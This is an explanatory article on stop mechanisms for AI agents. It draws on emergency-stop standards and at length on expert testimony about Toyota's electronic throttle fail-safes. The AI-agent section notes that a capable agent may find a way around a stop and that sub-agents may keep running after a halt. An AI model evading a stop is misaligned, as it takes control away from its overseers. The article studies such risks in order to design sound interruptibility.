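# Stop mechanisms for AI agents: lessons from failed overrides in vehicles and industrial control

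## What a stop mechanism consists of

A stop mechanism, also called an override, lets a person or a separate device halt a running system. The best-known kind is the red button on a factory machine. Trains, lifts, oil wells and chemical plants also have stop mechanisms. AI agents, which are programs in which a language model acts on other computer systems through software tools, have them too, but in a less settled form. Companies deployed many more of these agents from 2025 onwards. The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

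Overrides sometimes fail or cannot be used when needed. Investigators and expert witnesses have argued over such cases in car throttles, an airliner's trim system, a reservoir's pump controls, an oil well's blowout preventer and a chemical plant's safety controllers. Much of the argument concerns overrides that depended on software or shared parts with the system they had to stop. Most of the terms for these failures come from machine safety, where the emergency stop is an old and well-specified device.

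### One stop command, from trigger to safe state

A worker sees a colleague's sleeve caught between conveyor rollers that feed sheet metal into a cutter. That sight is the trigger, the event that calls for a stop. The worker then makes the decision to halt the machine and hits the red button. On a machine with automatic protection, a light beam across the rollers could supply the trigger and a circuit could make the decision.

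The command travels from the button along the stop path, the chain of hardware, software and permissions that carries it to the point where it takes effect. In a simple electrical design, a small current flows through the button's closed contacts while the machine runs. Pressing the button breaks this circuit, and a safety relay monitoring it cuts the current to a contactor, a heavy switch in the motor's supply line. Without current in its coil, the contactor springs open and cuts power to the motor, which is the final action. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, divides the equipment in the same order into input, processing and output elements.

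The machine runs only while current flows, so a cut wire stops it just as pressing the button does. The previous edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), calls for "direct opening action", in which the movement of the button forces the contacts apart through rigid parts, without depending on a spring. The button then latches mechanically, so the stop command persists after the worker lets go.

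The rollers now stand still without power. For this machine that is a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without further harm. Other machines need a different safe state. An aircraft, for example, cannot come to a standstill in flight. An electromagnetic chuck, the clamp that holds a steel workpiece in place, lets go when its power fails. ISO notes that magnetic chucks and braking devices may have to keep operating through an emergency stop.

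### Stop categories and the rules for an emergency stop

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories (IEC, 2016). A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce motion), and moving parts coast to rest. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine comes to rest under control, then cuts it. This lets a heavy spindle that would otherwise coast for a minute brake with its own motor. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

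Robot arms use all three. In a category 2 stop, Universal Robots' arms stay on their programmed path while they slow down, according to *Stop Categories*, a page of the robot maker's documentation. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a use for this kind of stop where robots and people share a space: the arm holds still under power while sensors detect a worker nearby, and it may resume by itself once the space is empty. Keeping the power on lets work restart sooner and reduces wear on the switchgear.

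A category 0 stop can work without the control software, whereas category 1 needs working controls until braking ends, and category 2 needs them for as long as the machine is stopped with its power on. For this reason, IEC requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. The exception is a machine on which removing the power would create a new danger. In that case, the controls must monitor the standstill and cut the power if the standstill fails.

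ISO 13850 requires that a single human action trigger the emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without disabling protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It must also be designed so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. This is demanding because the designer must work out in advance what a stop at any moment would do. The standard allows the emergency stop to complement guards and other safeguards, but not replace them.

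After someone presses the stop button, no start command may work until a person resets the button. The reset must only permit a restart, which takes a separate command. The European Union's Machinery Regulation contains the same rule. The separate command is needed because whoever resets the button may not be able to see everyone who is reaching into the machine. OSHA describes an accident that shows the danger, though it involved an ordinary protective sensor rather than a stop button. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light beam while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume its programme, and the robot struck the worker.

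A stop also has a "span of control", the machinery it halts. ISO requires each emergency stop to cover the whole machine by default, but allows it to cover a smaller section where, for example, halting all the linked machinery would create additional hazards. For machines that work together, the European Union requires stop controls that can also halt all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous.

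### How a stop path can fail

A stop path is independent if no fault or action in the controlled system can disable it. One example from OSHA's glossary is the limiting device on an industrial robot, which stops the arm at the edge of its permitted space and is independent of both the control program and the application programs. A programmer's mistake that sends the arm towards the edge therefore cannot switch off the device.

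The conveyor has a different weakness. Heavy current can weld a contactor's metal contacts together. If the motor has only one contactor and its contacts weld, the rollers keep turning even when the worker presses the button and the relay works correctly. That contactor is a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone makes the system unsafe. The usual remedy is to add a second contactor in series with the first, so that either can cut power to the motor.

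Doubling a part helps less than it seems to if one event can disable both copies, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For instance, a short circuit in the motor cable could send a surge through both contactors and weld them shut. Suppose, for illustration, that each contactor fails to open once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are unrelated, both contactors fail together once in a million demands. But if a surge has also welded both on one demand in 10,000, the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. Improving either contactor in other ways would hardly change that rate. Sensors raise a similar problem, and designers must also choose how many of them have to agree before the system stops.

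A fault containment region is a part of a system built so that a fault inside it cannot spread outside it. The conveyor's main controller forms one if the safety relay has its own housing and power supply and receives no commands from the controller. The controller can then crash or burn out without affecting the relay. If the stop function is instead a routine in the controller's program, a crash can disable both the machine's normal control and its override.

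Designers often add a watchdog, a timer that resets or stops a system unless the software checks in regularly. The program in a motor drive might have to restart the timer every tenth of a second. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and the drive shuts down. The watchdog detects only missing check-ins, so it does not catch a program that malfunctions but still restarts the timer on schedule.

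A dead-man system stops the machine when the signal from its operator or controller disappears. Workers who program a robot from inside its working area hold an enabling device, typically a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, as a frightened person might. IEC applies the same idea to radio control by requiring the machine to stop automatically once the link has been lost for a period set in the risk assessment.

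Protective devices may sit idle for months, so their faults can go undetected. If one of the conveyor's two contactors welds shut, the other still cuts the power. Every press of the button appears to work, and nobody learns that the backup is gone until the second contactor fails too. The weld is a latent failure, a fault in a protective device that stays unnoticed until someone needs the device.

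A proof test is a periodic test of the whole stop path, meant to reveal latent failures. For the conveyor, this means pressing the button and checking that each contactor has opened. Watching the rollers isn't enough, because they still stop when one contactor is welded shut. Under the 2006 edition of ISO's standard, designers should consider periodic testing where an emergency stop is used infrequently. OSHA recommends regularly checking a robot's stopping performance and whether anyone has changed its safety settings since the last inspection.

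### The parts of an AI agent

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when other software acts on that text. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from a customer database. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request, for instance to delete record 4117. The harness runs the matching tool, which connects to the database using a credential such as a password or access token. The database deletes the record and returns a confirmation, which the harness adds to the text it sends to the model next. This loop repeats until the task ends or something interrupts it. For a large job, the agent may also start sub-agents, which have their own loops and sometimes their own machines.

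A stop can act on any of these parts, with different results.

| Part | Where a stop could act | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company hosting the model refuses further requests | Tool calls that the harness has already started |
| Harness | An operator or a separate program ends its process | Jobs on other machines; sub-agents with their own processes |
| Tools | A gateway between the agent and outside services blocks calls | The agent's loop, which may try another route |
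| Credentials | The issuer withdraws them, so that services refuse new requests | Work that services accepted earlier |
| Sub-agents | An operator halts each one, or a shared gateway blocks them all | Any sub-agent that the operator does not know about |

Typing "stop" into the agent's conversation is the most obvious method and the least independent of the agent. The message reaches the model through the harness and works only if the model acts on it, so the stop path runs through the component that may be misbehaving. Ending the harness process from outside removes the model from the path, but the operator still needs access to the machine running the harness.

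*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), describes a range of stopping problems with AI agents at the far end. An escalator needs one button, a process plant has to shut down in sequence, and a railway has to coordinate stops across a network. With an agent, several parties may each control only one part, halting that part may not halt the others, and a sufficiently capable system may find a way around the stop. The last difficulty doesn't arise with a conveyor. The others resemble the span-of-control problem in a factory, except that an agent can start new sub-agents while it runs, so nobody can define once and for all what a stop has to cover.

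Halting the process does not cancel or reverse requests the agent has already sent. If the harness asks a database to delete a record and the operator ends the harness a moment later, the database normally continues the deletion because it runs separately, and it may detect the disconnection only when it tries to send the reply. An email already delivered stays in the recipient's inbox. A task that the agent scheduled on a cloud server for midnight will still run at midnight. Reversing such effects takes a different mechanism, such as a backup, a refund or a cancellation request, and some effects cannot be reversed.

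For the same reason, an abrupt stop is not always best. Ending the harness at once resembles a category 0 stop and could leave a set of linked records only partly changed. Letting the current step finish or roll back before withdrawing access is closer to category 1, but it requires the harness to keep working correctly for a little longer. Pausing an agent without removing its credentials resembles a category 2 stop, in which the power stays on.

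### Stop latency

Stop latency is the time from the start of harmful behaviour until the system has stopped having effects. It is a sum of four parts:

stop latency = detection + decision + propagation + completion of actions under way

Detection lasts until a person or device notices the harm, and the decision stage lasts until someone or something commits to a stop. Propagation is the time the command takes to travel along the stop path. Completion covers whatever the system still does after the command arrives, such as rollers coasting or a database processing requests it has already accepted.

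The first two parts can matter far more than the rest. Perez describes an accident on 27 February 2026 at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him and none pressed the marked stop button beside them, so a faster motor brake would have made no difference. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m., and the man died ten days later.

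Suppose the agent cleaning up the customer database starts deleting valid records at a constant 5 a second. An employee notices after 25 seconds and takes another 10 to decide to stop it. The command needs 3 seconds to reach the harness, and the database spends 2 more on deletions already in its queue. The stop latency is the sum of these times, 40 seconds, in which the agent has deleted 5 × 40 = 200 records. If the command had reached the harness instantly, 15 of them would have been saved. An alarm that caught the error after 5 seconds instead of 25 would have saved 100. At 500 deletions a second, the agent would have deleted 20,000 records in the same 40 seconds.

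## Toyota's electronic throttle and its four layers of protection

The accelerator pedal of a 2005 Toyota Camry sends electrical signals to a control unit instead of pulling a cable. Software in the unit sets the angle of the throttle, the valve that controls the engine's power by regulating its air supply. When the driver lifts a foot from the pedal, the command to cut power therefore goes through software. Toyota added protections that should have acted if that software failed.

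Most public knowledge of these protections comes from two experts who testified against Toyota in October 2013, in an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal crash. Michael Barr specialises in embedded software, the kind that runs inside devices, and his team had spent about 18 months studying Toyota's source code in a secure room. In his testimony slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, he divided the protections into four layers and argued that a single software failure could defeat all of them. Philip Koopman, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, had not seen the source code himself. In *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014), he set out the public evidence and noted that Toyota still disputed that its throttle system was flawed.

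### From the pedal to the throttle

Two sensors measure the pedal's position, and two more measure the throttle's. The control unit contains two chips that run software, a monitor chip and a main processor. The monitor chip converts the sensor voltages into numbers and passes them to the main processor, which calculates how far to open the throttle and also controls fuel and ignition. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, a study of the same car's software for the US road safety regulator, counted about 257,000 lines of code in the source files, excluding comments.

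The main processor runs 24 tasks, small programs that take turns using it. Barr compared them to the apps on a phone, except that all 24 should run all the time. Eight of them switch the sparks in the four cylinders on and off, and another handles fuel injection. The task that matters most here has a confidential name, so the trial participants called it Task X. It reads the pedal position and the cruise control, calculates a throttle angle and writes it to memory. A separate motor control task reads that angle and drives the electric motor that turns the throttle.

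Suppose the driver holds the pedal steady and Task X writes a command of 20%. The motor control task opens the throttle by 20% and holds it there. When the driver lifts off the pedal, Task X has to write a lower number, because the motor control task gets no other information about what the driver wants.

### How a task stops running

The operating system, which shares out the processor's time, keeps a table with one bit for each task. If a task's bit changes to zero, the task stops running until the processor restarts, which the experts called "task death". After Task X dies, neither the accelerator pedal nor the cruise control switches affect the throttle. The motor control task continues to run, so the throttle can stay where the last command put it.

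Radiation can corrupt memory by flipping a bit, and faulty software can corrupt it by writing to the wrong address. Some chips have error detection and correction circuits that catch bits flipped by radiation. NASA believed the main processor's memory had this protection because Toyota had said so, but according to Barr, the 2005 Camry lacked it. He also listed six types of programming defect that corrupt memory and reported finding all six in the Camry's code.

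One of the six is stack overflow. The stack is the memory where a program keeps temporary data for functions it has started but not finished. In the Camry it held 4,096 bytes. Toyota told NASA that the software would fill at most 41% of it, but Barr calculated 94%, which leaves about 246 bytes free instead of about 2,417. He attributed the difference to Toyota's omission of about 350 library and assembly-language functions, function calls made through stored addresses, and the space the operating system needs whenever it switches between tasks.

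The 94% figure for stack use excludes recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions, and takes up more of the stack each time, so actual use could be higher. The Camry's code contained recursion. NASA noted that safety-critical embedded software normally does not, and that without recursion the maximum stack use is simple to check. An overflow would spill into the adjoining memory, where, according to Koopman, the operating system keeps its own data, so it could switch off a task. He also criticised an assumption that any overflow would reset the system, which would have made the overflow fairly harmless. Barr said that the cheaper 2005 Corolla had a check that monitored the stack while the engine ran and that the Camry had none.

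In a 2012 deposition that Barr quoted, a Toyota witness named Ishii said that all software has bugs and that the issue was whether a given bug was important. On that view, the protections matter more than the bugs, since a defect that the protections always catch would rarely hurt anyone.

### Layer 1: mirrored variables

Mirroring means storing an important value twice, in different parts of memory, and comparing the copies. If a fault changes one copy, the mismatch reveals it. Toyota's engineers mirrored many variables, and NASA believed they had done so throughout. Barr found exceptions, including the throttle command and the operating system's internal data, which include the task table. If a flipped bit in that table ended Task X, there was therefore no second copy to reveal the error.

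Task X recalculates the throttle command every 8 milliseconds, so a false command would usually be overwritten quickly. Once Task X has stopped, the false command stays in memory, and the rest of the software treats a corrupted value of 50% exactly as if the driver were pressing the pedal. Barr argued that one event could both stop Task X and open the throttle, and compared memory corruptions to ricocheting bullets. This is harder to show than that one flipped bit can stop Task X, because the same event has to damage two separate places in memory. But the throttle can stick open without a corrupted command. If Task X stops while the throttle is well open, the last correct command stays in place and holds it open.

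### Layer 2: five fail-safe modes

The software also had five fail-safe modes. Three were "limp home" modes, which Toyota graded by how much the software could still rely on the pedal sensors. Another cut the fuel if the engine exceeded 2,500 rpm when it should have been idling. The fifth turned the engine off after certain serious faults.

All five fail-safes ran inside Task X. They could handle a broken pedal sensor, because Task X would still be running and could respond to the bad signal. But if Task X stopped, the fail-safes stopped too. Barr objected that the throttle control and the fail-safes shared one fault containment region, although engineers knew of other ways to arrange them. Most diagnostic trouble codes, the fault records that a mechanic reads afterwards, also depended on Task X, so its failure could easily go unrecorded.

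In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), Koopman raised a more general objection, asking why anyone should trust a check that runs on the same processor as the calculation it checks. "Once it has made a mistake, all bets are off," he told the jury. He accepted that such self-tests help, and cited a 2001 fault-tolerance paper suggesting they might catch 19 faults in 20. He wanted a second, separate processor to do the checking because of the remaining one in 20. Toyota's later cars raise the same problem, since, according to Koopman, the 2010 Camry's brake override, which cuts the throttle when the driver brakes, also ran in Task X.

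### Layer 3: a watchdog that a timer kept satisfied

The main processor also had a watchdog. The signal that restarted its timer came from an interrupt service routine, a short piece of code that the processor runs at each tick of a hardware clock, whatever the tasks are doing. EDN's article *Toyotas killer firmware* explained that after most task failures this routine kept running, so the watchdog never reset the processor.

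Koopman said that the watchdog could detect the death of only one task, which runs every millisecond. Toyota had designed the reset system to respond to an overloaded processor, among other things. A dead task uses no processor time, so the death of Task X would lower the load and make a reset for overload less likely. Even when the processor was overloaded, Barr said, the car could misbehave for up to 1.5 seconds before the reset. At 60 mph, a car travels about 40 metres in that time.

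In a sounder design, each task sets a flag when it finishes its work on schedule. A supervisor restarts the timer only if all the flags are set, then clears them for the next round. If Task X stopped, its flag would stay clear, the timer would run out and the processor would restart with all 24 tasks running. Koopman called it a requirement that the timer not be restarted if any task has died. Barr believed Toyota knew how to build a better watchdog, because he judged the one in the 2005 Prius superior.

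NASA had described a stronger system, in which a separate processor monitored the main one and each generated a regular pulse for the other to check. It also reported that several conditions triggered a reset, including an abnormal return value from a system call (a program's request to the operating system). That could have exposed a dead task, because the operating system can return an error code when another part of the software tries to use the task. But Barr found that the software explicitly discarded most of the operating system's error codes.

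The accounts may overlap if the reset condition covered only the few codes that the software kept. One of NASA's results is consistent with Barr's finding. In a scan with the code analysis tool Coverity, 209 of the 418 warnings came under "checked return", the tool's category for code that ignores the value a function returns. This does not confirm his finding, because some of those functions may not belong to the operating system. NASA also had about four months for its software study, far less than Barr's team.

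### Layer 4: the monitor chip and the brake echo check

The monitor chip had the best chance of catching a dead Task X because it ran separate software on a separate processor. One of its two kinds of check, a set of three "system guards", covered the part of the chain between the throttle command and the throttle, but didn't compare the command with what the driver wanted. If Task X died and left a command of 50%, a throttle open by 50% would pass these checks.

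The other check was the brake echo check. The main processor echoed the brake pedal's state back to the monitor chip, which compared it with the actual state. When Task X stopped running, the echo stopped updating, so a mismatch appeared only if the driver then pressed or released the brake. The chip then forced the throttle to idle after about 200 milliseconds and stalled the engine about three seconds later.

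| Brake when Task X dies | What the driver does next | Actual state / echo | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Presses the brake | Pressed / released | Throttle closes, then the engine stalls |
| Released | Does not brake | Released / released | None |
| Pressed | Holds, presses harder or pumps without fully letting go | Pressed / pressed | None |
| Pressed | Lifts the foot completely | Released / pressed | Throttle closes, then the engine stalls |

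The brake signal has only two values, so easing off or pumping the pedal without fully releasing it does not trigger the check. Koopman's practical test was whether the brake lights go out. Pumping also uses up the vacuum that assists the brakes. Koopman cited the regulator's measurements, which showed that holding a car against a wide-open throttle took an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal without vacuum and between 15 and about 44 pounds with it.

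According to Barr, Toyota's expert called the brake echo check a "designed fail-safe", but Barr disagreed. He argued that a fail-safe designed for the death of Task X would not wait for the driver to act and would never require anyone to take a foot off the brake in an emergency. He also thought that stalling the engine was the wrong response, because a reset would have restored normal control. Toyota's side could still point out that the check can act in the most common emergency, because the brake changes state when the driver loses control and then moves a foot from the accelerator to the brake. Barr said that the check was not completely reliable even then, but his slides do not give an example of it failing after such a change.

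Ishii testified that Toyota did not receive the source code for the monitor chip, which performed these checks, and held no design review of the code. NASA did not receive the code either, and its analysis covered only the main processor. Barr's team obtained the code from Denso, the supplier. Toyota could not read the code to check whether its last layer covered the failures that the other three missed, though the lack of a review does not prove that the code was bad.

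### The test with the brake already pressed

The plaintiffs' engineers tested this weakness in a car. In the run that Barr showed, the car was travelling at about 45 mph with the brake already on when Task X stopped running. The accelerator pedal no longer affected the speed. None of the fail-safes acted for more than 30 seconds, long enough for a car at a steady 45 mph to cover about 600 metres. When the driver then took their foot completely off the brake, the brake echo check detected the change and cut the power.

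Even a light touch on the brake when the software task died was enough to produce this result. A driver whose car does not slow down will normally press harder, which leaves the brake signal unchanged. The protection required the driver to release the brake, so much of the stop latency was spent waiting for the driver to do something that seems dangerous.

In a separate run, the cruise control was apparently active, since the chart marks a set speed of 68 mph. After the task died, the throttle stuck and the car accelerated past 90 mph over about 30 seconds, and no fail-safe acted. Barr considered this representative of task death on the road.

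These tests started with Task X already dead, so they show how the car responds to its death but don't measure how often it dies. The test with the brake on also doesn't explain why the throttle would be open. A driver who is braking has usually released the accelerator already, and a working Task X would have commanded idle within milliseconds. If the task died after that, the throttle would stay near idle unless something else, such as a second corruption, opened it. This sequence mattered when the experts argued about the cause of the crash.

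### The rule that Barr proposed

Barr argued that the monitor chip could have used a simpler rule, which was to reset the control unit if the driver is braking and the throttle is not closing. This rule checks only present conditions, so it would work even if the brake was already on when the task died. In the 45 mph test, the driver would not have had to lift their foot off the brake.

NASA's figures support his view that a reset is mild. The main processor restarts in about 94 milliseconds, including 30 to clear its memory, and people in a moving car do not notice. At 45 mph the car travels about two metres in that time. Clearing the memory also removes the corrupted bit, so all 24 tasks start again. However, the car's event data recorder does not log a reset, so investigators could not find it afterwards.

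Barr put the added cost per car at $0.00 because the chip already had enough memory and processing capacity and the necessary electrical connections. That figure covers only the hardware, not the work of designing the rule and testing that it never resets the engine by mistake. The rule also works only after the driver brakes, which was one of Barr's objections to the echo check, but a driver in a runaway car is likely to brake anyway.

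### What happened when each task died

The plaintiffs' case rested on more than Task X. Barr's slides list the result of ending each of the 24 tasks separately, based on the source code and on vehicle tests by both sides' experts. The results, grouped by outcome, are as follows.

| Outcome | Number of tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected in at least one vehicle test | 15 | Eight spark tasks; wheel, crank and engine speed; four others |
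| Detected only after a pedal changed | 4 | Task X, motor control and two tasks labelled "rcv" |
| Engine stalled without a pedal change | 4 | Fuel injection and three others |
| Watchdog reset the control unit | 1 | The 1-millisecond task |

The single reset is consistent with Koopman's description of the watchdog. The slides label two of the four stalls as mechanical, meaning the engine could not keep running. A protective function therefore caught only three of the 24 deaths without the driver moving a pedal.

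An undetected task death would not necessarily make the car run away. A dead spark task, for example, would more plausibly make one cylinder misfire than open the throttle. The count of 15 undetected deaths is better evidence about the watchdog, which in Barr's view should have detected all 24. "Not detected" means that the protections missed the death in at least one test, and they may have caught it in others.

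The tests in the table ended one task at a time, but memory corruption can end several at once. With 24 tasks, each running or dead, there are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible states. Tasks can also die at different speeds, pedal positions and points in the software's execution. No test programme could cover every combination, and Barr described the tests so far as samples. The same limit applies to Toyota's own testing. Koopman cited about 35 million miles of driving and 11 million hours of tests on individual software modules, and argued that even this much testing could not find all the rare failures in a fleet of millions of vehicles.

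### Layered protection and independence

Toyota's main technical reply was that the throttle system had layers of protection. Barr accepted that the layers existed but said they had gaps through which the same fault could pass. Koopman reported that Toyota's software expert, who worked for the engineering firm Exponent, told the jury that no realistic fault in the throttle system explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. Exponent's public report had argued much the same, adding that the firm could not find a test of the whole system that produced uncontrolled acceleration.

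The test with the brake already on seems to contradict that last point, but only for someone who counts the death of Task X as realistic. The tests cannot settle this, because the engineers chose the fault. Koopman approached it through the rate of random hardware faults. He took one fault per 100,000 hours of operation for each chip, the favourable end of a published range, and assumed that 2% of faults are dangerous:

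10 faults per million hours × 0.02 = 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours

Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year. If each runs for an hour a day, one year's production runs for about 157 million hours a year. At 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours, each type of chip would produce about 31 a year, or one every 11.6 days. Software faults would add to the total.

The calculation makes it hard to dismiss hardware faults as too rare to consider, but it does not show that 31 Camrys a year accelerate out of control. The rate covers dangerous chip faults of every kind, and Koopman acknowledged that the fail-safes catch some of them. A runaway like those in the tests requires a fault that stops Task X while the throttle is open, or one that both stops Task X and opens the throttle. The calculation gives no rate for such faults.

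Koopman's main argument, which did not depend on the rate, was that any safety-critical system with a single point of failure is defective. He identified one in the sensor inputs. The pedal has two sensors, but both signals pass through the same input block on the monitor chip, so a fault there could give the main processor two matching but wrong readings. He told the District Court of Oklahoma County that this made the two chips one fault containment region, even though they were physically separate.

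In the design he recommended, each chip reads its own sensor and the two exchange their values. If one reads 15 degrees and the other 16, they keep running, because sensors never agree perfectly. If one reads 16 and the other 30, the system shuts down or resets both processors, without needing to identify which one is wrong. This exchange alone would not detect a dead task, so each chip would also have to compare its own calculation with what the throttle was doing. The monitor chip would have its own pedal reading, so it could make that comparison even if the driver had not touched the brake.

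## How experts argued the cause in the Toyota and Ford acceleration cases

The 2005 Camry kept no record that could show, after a crash, whether Task X had stopped running, so anyone who blamed the software for a particular crash had to rely on inference. Between 2010 and 2018, NASA, an Oklahoma jury and two federal judges each weighed such inferences. They reached different conclusions, partly because they were answering different questions.

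### NASA's findings and the Transportation Secretary's announcement

In February 2010, Congress held hearings on Toyota's recalls for sticking accelerator pedals and for floor mats that trapped the pedal. Members asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to find out whether electronics could also cause unintended acceleration, and NHTSA brought in NASA engineers the next month.

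NASA's team began with the 426,911 complaints about all makes of vehicle that NHTSA had received from owners from 2000 to 2010. Reviewers classified 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, including 3,054 in Toyotas. More than half of the reported events involved a large throttle opening with no known cause, and in many of these the driver also said that the brakes had not worked. The number of complaints rose with publicity but did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced electronic throttles.

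NHTSA also supplied six Camrys acquired from owners who had complained. The engineers exposed them to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in a typical certification test. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened. The engineers could raise the engine speed only by feeding a large audio signal into two isolated pedal wires, which would not happen on the road. They found no Toyota that reproduced a large unintended throttle opening by itself.

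The team identified two theoretical ways the electronics could cause a runaway without leaving a trouble code. In the first, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, each within a narrow range of resistance, would together imitate a pressed pedal. The team found the first of these faults in a complainant's car, where a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that grows from tin plating, had connected the two sensor outputs. In tests with this fault, the throttle was jumpy and could open fully, but it closed when the driver released the pedal. In the second, a malfunction in the main processor's software would open the throttle and keep the fuel and ignition working, and the monitor chip would fail to detect it. The team searched the code for anything that could cause this malfunction and found nothing.

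NASA described its access to Toyota's design and source code as unrestricted, but that access did not include the monitor chip's code. Its engineers could not observe what happened inside the control unit's hardware during tests, and they left timing faults and Toyota's process for managing hazards out of the study. In response to an outside theory that cosmic rays could flip bits in the control unit, the team cited several defences, including error correction in the memory. According to Barr, the memory had no error correction.

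The team concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur" and that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a complex system free of errors. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further when he presented the results on 8 February 2011. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," he said in a press release that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) later reposted. Michael Kirsch, who led the NASA study, was more careful, saying that the team "can't say it's impossible" (Los Angeles Times, *Sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles not an electronic issue, U.S. study finds*). The consulting firm Safety Research & Strategies (2011) accused LaHood of mischaracterising the report and complained that reporters could not ask about its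 contents because NHTSA had not released it before the press conference.

The more likely a search was to find a fault, the stronger the evidence against that fault when the search finds nothing. If ordinary radio interference could open the throttle, NASA's tests would probably have shown it. NASA's software study was incomplete, so it is weaker evidence against a software fault. LaHood's statement ruled out both causes with equal confidence.

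According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, NHTSA can establish a safety defect only by proving that substantial numbers of failures have occurred or are likely to occur, and that they pose an unreasonable risk. Someone who sues over a single crash has to prove less about the fleet but more about the car involved.

### Bookout v. Toyota and "more likely than not"

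In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, the car would not slow down. It ran down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, and the case reached a jury in October 2013.

Barr was the plaintiffs' main software witness. Barr (2013), in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, recounts that he had published his first thoughts on NASA's report in early 2011 and that lawyers for numerous people suing Toyota retained him half a year later. His argument about the crash had five steps:

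1. About 18 months of source-code review had found defects that can corrupt memory, and corrupted memory can stop a task.
2. Engineers had stopped tasks deliberately in test cars. With Task X dead, the throttle could stay open and the fail-safes could miss it.
3. Skid marks and witness evidence indicated that Bookout had been trying to stop. She had pulled the parking brake, and one rear tyre left a mark about 150 feet long.
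4. Neither a floor mat nor a mechanical fault explained the crash.
5. A software malfunction was therefore more likely than not to have caused it.

American civil cases usually require proof that a claim is "more likely than not" true, meaning a probability above one half. Barr acknowledged that he could not say with certainty exactly which defect had affected Bookout's car. Restarting the car would have erased any corrupted bit before an inspection could find it.

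Toyota argued that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and realized it too late to stop by braking. The skid marks do not clearly contradict this, since they show that she tried to stop at the end but not which pedal she had pressed before. At 45 mph, for example, a car covers 150 feet in a little over two seconds. The elimination in step 4 also left out this main rival explanation, because an inspection can rule out a trapped floor mat but not a foot on the wrong pedal. The jury had to rely on Bookout and the other witnesses to decide whether she had pressed the wrong one.

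The brake echo check raised a further difficulty. If Task X was already dead when Bookout first pressed the brake, the check should have closed the throttle. A runaway that lasted down the ramp therefore required a less common sequence, in which either Task X died after she started braking and something else opened the throttle or kept it open, or the check itself failed. Barr's theory that one corruption can do several kinds of damage makes such a sequence possible but does not establish how often it happens.

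Whether software or pedal error was the more likely cause depends on how often each causes crashes of this kind, and nobody knew either rate. Suppose pedal error causes 20 such crashes for every one that software causes. The evidence from the ramp must then be more than 20 times as probable under a software fault as under pedal error for software to be the more likely cause. If it is 40 times as probable, the odds are 40 to 20 in favour of software, a probability of about 67%. NASA had concluded that the available data did not allow an accurate estimate of how often pedal error was the cause, and Koopman's estimate of chip faults did not separate out those that open a throttle. Experts and jurors therefore had to judge whether software was "more likely than not" the cause without a calculated probability.

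Some safety engineers suspected that the whole wave of complaints was a social phenomenon, in which publicity led drivers to blame their cars. Ladkin (2013) replied on a mailing list, in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, that Bookout's crash happened in 2007 and that most of the reports came in 2009 and later. This answers the publicity point well, though drivers also press the wrong pedal when there is no publicity.

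Complaints from other drivers were of limited use in court. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Morning Trial Proceedings* (2013) records a dispute over Toyota emails that contained such accounts, including a long letter from one driver about his incident. Judge Patricia Parrish said she would delete these second-hand statements unless the plaintiffs could show an exception to the hearsay rule.

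On 24 October 2013 the jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for the rights of others, which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, but Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum first. The verdict did not identify a software defect, and because of the settlement no higher court reviewed the inference. Two weeks earlier a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota in the Uno case, which centered on a missing brake override.

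### When a federal judge lets an expert testify

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four conditions for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts, the methods must be reliable, and the expert must have applied them reliably to the case. The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* makes the judge responsible for keeping out unreliable expert testimony. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other specialists have reviewed it, what its error rate is and whether the field accepts it. They may weigh these questions differently from case to case.

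The jury, not the judge, is supposed to decide which expert is right. Weak but admissible evidence goes to the jury, and the other side can attack it in cross-examination. An expert's opinion does not have to cover everything the plaintiff must prove, and it may build on another expert's work.

### St. John: a chain that no single expert completed

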